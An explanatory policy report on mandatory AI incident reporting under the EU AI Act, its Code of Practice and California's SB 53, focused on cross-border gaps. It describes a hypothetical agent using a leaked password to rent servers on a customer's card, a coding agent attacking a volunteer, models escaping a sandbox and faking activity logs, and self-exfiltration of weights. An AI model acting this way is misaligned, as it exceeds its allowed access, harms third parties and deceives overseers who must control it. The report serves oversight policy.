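# Mandatory AI Incident Reporting Laws and Their Cross-Border Blind Spots

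## What AI incident reports are for

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority, or another body responsible for safety, that an AI system has caused harm or come close to causing it. Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals and drug makers have filed similar reports for decades, but the duty is new for AI. The European Union, California, New York and China now require some companies to report some events, and their laws differ on most details.

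AI incident reporting laws are meant to settle who must be told when an AI system does something dangerous in one country, but many governments have not decided this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, assessed 24 countries on public evidence up to the end of August 2026. Six had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and seven had similarly stable arrangements for notifying other countries of risks and running joint exercises. These figures are a rough guide because the sample is small and the grades rest on published documents.

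### What a report can do

A report can help the authority that receives it respond, by ordering a fix or sending investigators. It can also warn other people who face the same danger, and it adds to a record that lawmakers can use when they revise the rules. An authority can respond and keep records using only the reports it receives, but a warning works only if the report, or its content, reaches the people at risk, who may be in another company or country.

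An incident record is better when it includes foreign cases. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposes 29 common criteria for describing an incident. The aim is to let governments learn from harms that first appeared elsewhere. The framework does not change national rules or require anyone to share information.

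A reporting system that works well for learning from incidents may work badly for punishment, and vice versa. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries and found that few pursue both aims, because a company that expects a fine has reason not to report. The usual model for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined the railway version. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join such a system, since they compete hard and already share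 little about their models.

Some evidence also supports mandatory reporting. One study found that when states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 percent on average, possibly because firms took more care.

### Why the report has to travel

Warning matters a great deal when an AI system is gaining resources. Resource acquisition means that an AI system or its users gain money, computing power, data, access to accounts, communication channels or the authority to make decisions. This may hurt nobody at the time, but it increases what the system or its users can do next.

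Agents are the systems most likely to do this on their own. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, with little human involvement. Suppose a laboratory is testing an agent on a programming task. The agent finds a password left in a public file, uses it to log in to a customer's account at a cloud company abroad, and rents forty servers on the customer's stored bank card to finish faster. On the third day the laboratory notices, stops the agent and writes to its own regulator.

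Three other parties could use that information. The cloud company could close the account and look for the same password elsewhere on its system. The bank could refuse the next payment. A rival laboratory could check whether its own similar agent does the same thing, and patch or monitor it. They can act on the letter only if the regulator tells them about it promptly, because after a month the money will be gone and someone else may have found the password.

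The rival laboratory belongs on that list because AI models share weaknesses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, often work on many companies' models once they work on one. The report concludes that there needs to be a way to pass findings about one model to everyone who may have to act on them.

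For the two days and more before the laboratory noticed, it could not direct or stop its agent. That is loss of control in the plain sense that matters for reporting: an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set, and the developer cannot direct or stop it at the time. Many researchers reserve the phrase for something much worse. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes, applies it to systems that are outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, reviewed the definitions in use and found no agreement among them. They propose three degrees:

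- deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain;
- bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain;
- strict loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe, human extinction being their example.

The forty servers would be a deviation. A reporting law that covered only strict loss of control would collect nothing until it was too late to matter, so the modest definition is more useful here. Small gains also matter because, in Stix and colleagues' account, a serious loss of control becomes possible once AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough resources, permissions and capabilities. After that, a malfunction can set it off.

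Outsiders can often remove one of those conditions. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) audited 22 published incident reports and found that in 20 of them the agent's environment allowed the out-of-bounds action to succeed. When someone other than the developer owns that environment, the owner is the one who can change it to block such actions.

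### Five questions for a reporting law

Whether a warning gets through depends on how a law answers five questions:

1. Who must report?
2. What event triggers the duty?
3. When does the clock start, and when does it end?
4. Who receives the report?
5. Who else may see it, and who else must?

Most laws put the duty to report on developers, and there is a good argument for that. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that for most kinds of AI incident, the developer is almost the only party able to see the danger before harm occurs and has the least incentive to disclose it. Without a duty to report, the public learns what journalists happen to find. The OECD's public tracker draws its cases from news articles, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that these are probably only a subset of what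 occurs.

Developers do not see every sign of an incident, though. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, that the signs may be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the firms that build products on a model. Sometimes it is also unclear who would have the duty to report. In one of the ten cases that Gomez and colleagues studied, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Their study lists both the agent's operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

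When a reporting deadline starts matters more than it may seem. If an intrusion goes unnoticed, a deadline of 15 days from the event can fall weeks before one of 15 days from its discovery. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's reporting template has fields for a start date, an end date and a detection date but doesn't formally define them, so the "end" might be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. What a company must submit by the deadline also matters, because a short early notice gives much better warning than a complete report that arrives late. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest that a company should send a short notice soon after discovery and add the results of its investigation later.

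A regulator that receives incident reports can compel and punish, but a body without those powers may hear more. Others can count on a warning only if the law requires the recipient to share what it learns. If the law merely permits sharing, the choice falls to an official who may have little time and good reason to worry about trade secrets.

### Harm, hazard and near miss

What triggers a report depends on which of two definitions of an incident is in use. A harm-based definition covers only events that have harmed somebody or something, while a hazard-based definition also covers events that could plausibly have led to harm.

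In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, written for the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024) distinguish AI incidents from AI hazards. An "AI incident" directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" could plausibly lead to one of these. They count a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, as a hazard. Wei and Heim instead use "hazard" for a dangerous condition that exists before anything happens, such as a password in a public file, and treat a near miss as a kind of incident.

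Small facts can determine whether an event is an incident or a hazard. In the invented example, the customer lost money, which the OECD treats as harm to property, so the event is an incident, though hardly a serious one. If the bank had declined the card, the agent's same conduct would have been only a hazard.

Sidhu and colleagues find that policy definitions, including the EU's, mostly require harm that has already occurred, while some independent databases also include events that nearly caused harm. California's definition, which New York adopted, mostly requires harm but also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The survey does not settle where an incident ends and a near miss begins, or whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

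The main argument for collecting near misses is that they are far more common than harmful events. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. Another estimate is that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Nobody has established that AI failures follow a similar pattern, but if they do, a law that requires reports only of incidents that cause harm misses most of the available lessons.

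Gomez and colleagues also argue that a developer may see a dangerous event without learning its results. For example, it may know that someone stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) but never learn what the thief did with them. If the duty to report depends on confirmed harm, the developer cannot tell whether it has to report the theft. Public health has long handled this problem by requiring countries to notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. Gomez and colleagues want similar automatic triggers for AI where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and its results.

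One of Gomez and colleagues' test cases shows what a near miss can look like. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, the digital keys that let software act on an account. Little harm followed, but an attacker could have used those tokens to do a great deal. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that required near-miss reports as of April 2026.

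Wide triggers may produce so many reports that an authority misses the one that matters, and vague wording lets companies avoid reporting at all. Wei and Heim describe carmakers who exploited unclear American rules on safety defects by denying that a defect existed; one later recalled its cars for the defect it had denied. The case for some hazard-based trigger is still strong for resource acquisition, because a new account or a rack of rented servers is usually harmless on the day the agent gets it. A short list of specific events, on the smallpox model, would prevent much of the excess reporting.

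### The California argument for adverse-event reporting

The working group behind the California report made the fullest official US case for reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the work, and the final version appeared in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill. It used the term "adverse event reporting", which comes from medicine, where regulators collect reports of side effects once a drug or vaccine is in use.

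Bommasani and colleagues assume that no safety policy prevents every serious failure, so governments need to know what happens after release. A reporting system can reveal kinds of harm that no regulator thought to list. It can also push companies to fix faults before they cause expensive accidents, and it gives government and industry a common set of facts. The researchers also expect reporting to be cheap compared with other regulation, since a company pays for a report only when something goes wrong.

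They acknowledge several difficulties. Somebody must define a reportable event and read the reports, which can be expensive. The mandatory American system for cyber incidents is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, although they think its benefits far exceed that. Companies also may not comply, since reporting of adverse vaccine reactions has been patchy even where it is compulsory.

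They advise starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms and widening it as reports come in, with reporting compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. This is in tension with the first benefit they claim, because a short list of known harms is a poor way to discover unknown ones. To address this, they propose regular reviews and enough legal authority for the agency to expand the list itself, though much depends on whether the agency uses that authority.

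Bommasani and colleagues say that reports should go to other agencies with relevant expertise, and that it "could be worth" letting an agency pass anonymised findings to other developers. In the hypothetical case, the rival laboratory might learn of the incident this way. But the cloud company and the bank are abroad, and none of their four principles for a reporting system mentions a foreign government.

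## The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or policing, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. They have different recipients and start dates, and so far only Article 55 has had any practical effect.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

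### Two duties, two recipients

Article 73 binds providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use (credit scoring and emergency-call triage, for example) or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts.

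The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text as amended to July 2026, requires the provider to report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it acts.

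Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and that the Commission can also designate other models.

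Article 55 is much shorter than Article 73 and sets no fixed deadline for the company to report or for the AI Office to respond. It also contains the reporting duty that matters most to the leading AI laboratories, since Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and a chatbot or coding agent is not high-risk merely because it is powerful.

### The four harms

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it results, directly or indirectly, in one of four harms:

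- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

All four kinds of serious incident describe harm that has already happened. An AI agent that quietly gains money, servers or passwords has caused a serious incident only if one of these harms follows.

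The Commission set out how it reads these terms in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which it published for comment in September 2025. Some of its readings are generous. Indirect harm counts, so a system that misreads a scan has caused a serious incident if the doctor relies on it and the patient suffers serious harm. Other readings are narrow:

- A disruption is irreversible if, for example, someone must rebuild physical infrastructure or essential records are gone for good. A blackout that ended the next morning would probably not qualify, however many homes it darkened.
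- A breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale.
- Damage to property should in any case exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. That test suits a machine or a building, and it is hard to apply to money taken from a bank account.

The draft also excludes harm that results from unexpected use or user error, as opposed to misuse the provider could reasonably have foreseen.

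Article 55 binds companies that provide AI *models*, such as the laboratories, but the Act defines a serious incident only for AI *systems*, as the European Commission acknowledges in the draft. A model is the trained core, and a system is a product built around it, with an interface and perhaps tools such as a browser.

The theft of a model's weights from a laboratory's servers is difficult to fit into Article 3(49)'s definition of a serious incident, because no AI system has malfunctioned and nobody has yet been harmed. Such a theft would still interest a regulator more than almost any other event at a laboratory.

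### Deadlines under the Act and the Code of Practice

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the AI Office published in July 2025, fills much of this gap. Its safety and security chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers the most capable models. Commitment 9 of that chapter turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines that mostly match those in Article 73.

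| Event | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

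Article 73 also sets a two-day reporting deadline for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. The Commission's draft guidance applies this deadline only to infringements that are also serious incidents.

These deadlines are all outer limits. Under Article 73, a provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did. The 15 days run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the serious incident. Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A laboratory that reads about a break-in on 1 March and traces it to its own model on 1 April therefore has until 6 April to report it. To limit such delays, signatories agree to look for incidents in sources such as police and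 media reports, social media and incident databases.

The first report under the Code can be incomplete. It covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence that it was involved, the company's response, and any actions the company recommends to the authorities. The company notes anything it does not yet know. It then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds a root cause analysis. Wei and Heim recommend a similar arrangement for severe incidents.

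The five-day category is the most useful for incidents involving resource acquisition. It covers cyberattacks and the "self-exfiltration" of weights, in which a model copies itself out of secure storage. But its legal basis is weak, because the Act's definitions prevail where they conflict with the Code's glossary, and a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four harms in Article 3(49). A company could argue that a breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of those harms. The law firm Latham & Watkins also lists the reporting criteria among the questions that the Code leaves open.

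If the laboratory whose agent used a stray password to rent forty servers on a customer's card had signed the Code, and the agent ran on a released model, the cautious choice would be to report a cyberattack within five days of learning about it. But the laboratory could argue that the breach was not "serious", or that a loss of a few thousand euros is not serious harm to property, and either argument might succeed.

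The Code requires signatories to assess loss of control as one of four specified systemic risks, alongside cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But loss of control is not among the events for which Commitment 9 sets a reporting deadline. If a company loses the ability to stop its model for a day, it faces no deadline under that commitment unless a listed event follows.

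### Near misses in the Code

The Code does not require separate reports of near misses, but a company's final incident report must include any connected patterns it has found, which may include data on near misses. Near misses are also one of the grounds for updating a Model Report, the document in which a company explains to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The company must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally.

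The grounds for an update include near misses involving "a similar model", and the glossary does not limit that term to a company's own products. A company that learned a rival's agent had nearly caused a serious incident might therefore have to rethink its own risk assessment, but the Code does not provide a way for it to find out about such near misses.

Small incidents can also go unreported because nobody has to add them together. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* found that neither the EU nor California has a mechanism for combining related incidents that are each too small to report (cited in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The Code lets a company put several similar incidents into one report, but each must already be serious.

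### What signing the Code changes

A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged the Code adequate for this purpose, according to the law firm act legal in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The benefit is mainly certainty, because a company that reports a death on the ninth day has a good answer to any charge of undue delay.

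The duty to report comes from the Act, so it still applies to a company that refuses to sign an approved code. Under *Article 55*, a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission asks non-signatories to submit a report on how they intend to do this. They file this report, and any serious incident reports, through EU SEND, a secure document platform.

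In practice, a non-signatory has no fixed number of days to report. If it reported the theft of model weights after three weeks, the AI Office would have to argue that this was an undue delay. The Office could cite the five-day deadline that signatories accept, but that deadline is voluntary and does not bind non-signatories.

### The template and the missing guidance

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025), its fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. As act legal points out, the form lacks a field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final, even though the Code requires all three. Sidhu and colleagues also complain that the form does not define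 its start and end dates.

High-risk systems have a separate form. The European Commission released it with the draft guidance on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Article 73 had required the guidance by 2 August 2025, so even the draft was late. The Commission does not appear to have issued a final version. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* after the changes of July 2026.

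The delay has done little harm so far, because Article 73 does not yet bind anyone in practice. The draft leaves general-purpose models to the Code and separate guidelines, so a final version may not settle what counts as a serious incident for those models.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements. These provisions apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for safety components and other regulated products.

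The Omnibus does not list Article 73 among the provisions it postpones, so on a literal reading its duty to report has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the duty binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not yet apply. Latvijas Banka therefore gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the start dates for reporting too.

Even then, coverage will grow slowly. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before those dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A hiring tool that went on sale in 2026 and never changed significantly could stay outside Article 73 indefinitely.

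The Omnibus also moved some reports from national authorities to the AI Office. The AI Office is now solely responsible for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model. There are exceptions, including critical infrastructure and most regulated products, which stay with national authorities. The AI Office is also responsible for systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

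A new Article 75(1a) requires providers of high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office to report serious incidents to that office. The Article 73 deadlines still apply. The AI Office must then promptly pass the relevant information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is located.

The country that the AI Office must inform is often not the one that needs the warning. For example, an American company with a legal representative in Ireland might provide an emergency-call system that runs on the company's own model. If the system gives a call in Poland too low a priority and the patient dies, the report would ordinarily go to the Polish authority. Under Article 75(1a), it goes instead to the AI Office, which must inform the Irish authority. The AI Office can also tell the Polish authority, but Article 75(1a) does not require it to.

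### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has required companies to report incidents since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for failing to do so until 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, so an incident that involves only an older model may still legally go unreported.

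Article 101 of the Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

The AI Office has similar powers over the AI systems that it alone oversees. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily income or turnover to force it to submit to an investigation or answer a formal demand for information.

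CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises a document in which the AI Office expects to keep relying on technical discussions with companies, and to use formal powers such as fines where those discussions fall short. If Wei and Heim are right about the fear of punishment, this approach may encourage companies to be frank. However, a company that stays silent may also face little immediate risk unless someone else informs the AI Office.

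The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report possible violations, and separate complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on general-purpose models.

### Research, testing and national security

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until the system or model goes on the market or into service. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A laboratory whose unreleased model breaks into another company's servers during a test can therefore argue that it does not have to report the incident to the AI Office. It is disputed whether the exclusion covered the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share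 AI models.

Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which remains subject to the Act. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the legal requirements. An agent that escapes from a laboratory test does not fit this definition well, because nobody intended it to operate outside the laboratory.

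There are arguments for a wider duty. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* reproduces a passage from the Act's preamble that calls for a report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. Signatories of the Code agree to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that a provider can sometimes keep a model outside the rules by using it only for internal processes, but not if the model carries systemic risk.

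Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter authoritatively. A preamble can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and a voluntary code cannot widen the law. The argument for reporting is strongest when the company is testing a variant of a model already on the market, because the Code generally treats different versions as the same model, including versions with few or no safeguards. It is weakest for a completely new model that nobody outside the laboratory has used.

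Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. A product that serves both an army and ordinary businesses stays within the Act because its purpose is not exclusively military. The exclusion also refers only to systems, so a company that sells a general-purpose model to the public keeps its duties under Article 55 even when a defence ministry builds a system on that model. It is much less clear whether the company must report incidents that occur inside the ministry.

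### Confidentiality

Article 55 applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to all information the AI Office obtains under it, including trade secrets. Those rules require the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect business secrets and source code, the conduct of investigations, and public and national security.

Article 78's confidentiality rules do not affect the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders, and they permit confidential exchanges with some regulators outside the EU. But neither article requires the AI Office to publish an incident report, or to tell a rival laboratory or a cloud company what it has learned. In the case of the forty servers, an official would have to decide that a warning was worth the effort and write one that revealed no trade secrets.

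For the systems the AI Office supervises, the Omnibus adds that the office may use information gathered through its supervisory powers only for the purposes of the Act. The office must publish its decisions on non-compliance, including the company's name and any penalty. The public might therefore first hear of an incident when the office penalizes the company for hiding it, which can happen up to five years after the infringement ends.

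## California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires AI developers to report a short list of very serious events to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. Most of these events count only if someone has already died or been injured, or if the damage is enormous. State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the July 2026 incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face.

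Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. It concludes that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

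### Who must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. The count includes computing used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Neither definition mentions where the developer is based.

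| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers |
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, by the time of release | All frontier developers |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers only |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments when releasing a model | Large frontier developers only |
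| Send Cal OES summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers only |
| Give staff an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | Large frontier developers only |

Cloud providers and companies that build products on someone else's model have no duty to report, although any member of the public may do so. The Act encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that a non-frontier model had already been involved in one of the company's own incidents, in which its models got into outside organisations' systems during tests, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

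The duty to report applies to unreleased models, and the official form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. California's law is much clearer here than the EU's, which exempts research and testing. A small gap may remain for a model partway through training, because it might not yet have reached the threshold of 10^26 operations.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

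Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

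- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model's use with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Property can be intangible, so money in a bank account should count, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

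The words "single incident" matter for resource acquisition. If an agent stole $200 million ten times, for a total of $2 billion, the developer could argue that these were ten incidents and that none reached the threshold.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out), if someone dies or suffers a bodily injury as a result;
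2. harm that occurs when a catastrophic risk, as defined above, becomes reality;
3. loss of control over a frontier model, if this kills or physically injures someone;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under conditions set out below.

A company must report a theft of model weights that injures someone, even if the injury is as minor as a broken wrist, but it does not have to report one that causes only financial loss, however large. The Act's whistleblower provisions use a broader definition that also covers thefts causing damage to, or loss of, property, but that definition helps determine which employees are protected, not what a company must report. Because the legislature included property in one definition and left it out of the other, a court would probably not read it into the reporting duty.

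**Catastrophic harm** is the only kind of incident that covers purely financial damage, and the natural reading is that the damage must exceed $1 billion. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that the law left "gaping holes", because a cyberattack could be very significant without costing that much.

The Act does not define **loss of control**, though the definition affects reporting only if someone is hurt. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the same hearing that the term has both technical and legal meanings, and that the company considers several factors, including whether the model was pursuing the objective it was given and whether humans could contain it. If pursuing the given objective counted heavily, an agent that broke into a stranger's servers to finish its assigned task might not be considered out of control.

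The deception category is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring reports of near misses, because it does not require any harm. An incident qualifies only if the model deceives its own developer, not just a customer or a cloud company, in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This last condition leaves developers a lot of discretion, because they must judge whether the deception has made more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses materially more likely, and the Act does not explain how to measure this.

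SB 53's exception for evaluations applies only to deception, and only when the evaluation was designed to bring that deception about. A model that unexpectedly deceived its developer during a hacking test could therefore still trigger a report. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception more broadly, saying the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its models escaped, which tested how well they could hack. The committees' background paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), omits deception from its summary of reportable incidents.

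Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of Cal OES, told the hearing that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold. Bauer-Kahan followed up by asking about the casualty and billion-dollar figures. Later that month, outside investigators reported that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. That report raises the question of deception much more directly, though someone would still have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased. In September, a Cal OES spokesperson told the outlet that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

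The hypothetical agent that rented forty servers with a stolen password would not trigger a report in California, because it injured nobody, caused a loss that was tiny by the Act's standards, and did not deceive the laboratory. If it had hidden the rentals from the laboratory's monitoring, the laboratory would have had to decide whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

### The two reporting clocks

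Section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, sets two deadlines:

| Situation | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Any critical safety incident | 15 days after the developer discovers it | Cal OES |
| A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after the developer discovers the risk | An appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction |

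The developer must make the 24-hour report to an authority appropriate to the incident. This need not be Cal OES, and the section does not limit the choice to California or even the United States. If the people in danger were in Toronto, the appropriate authority might be the Toronto police. This is the only duty in SB 53 under which a developer could have to warn a foreign public body directly. Its scope is uncertain because the developer must disclose "as required by law", and the section does not identify which law.

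It is also unclear whether a company that has called the police must still report to Cal OES, since the 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule. Reporting to both is safer.

A more serious weakness is that the 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as one only after someone has been hurt. If a laboratory learns that thieves plan to use its stolen model to attack a hospital tomorrow, the danger is imminent, but there may not yet be a critical safety incident. The laboratory might call the police because of other laws or out of a sense of decency, but SB 53 probably would not require it to.

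The report can be very short. The form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The Act does not require the developer to name victims, explain the cause or describe a fix. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to, whereas signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must send updates.

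### An example: stolen weights and no injury

Suppose that on 3 March a contractor copies the weights of a laboratory's newest frontier model to a server abroad. The laboratory discovers the theft on 10 March. Nobody is known to have been hurt.

The theft is an exfiltration of weights, but it has not resulted in death or bodily injury. The laboratory can no longer direct or stop the stolen copy, which might count as loss of control, but that category also requires an injury. The model has not deceived anyone.

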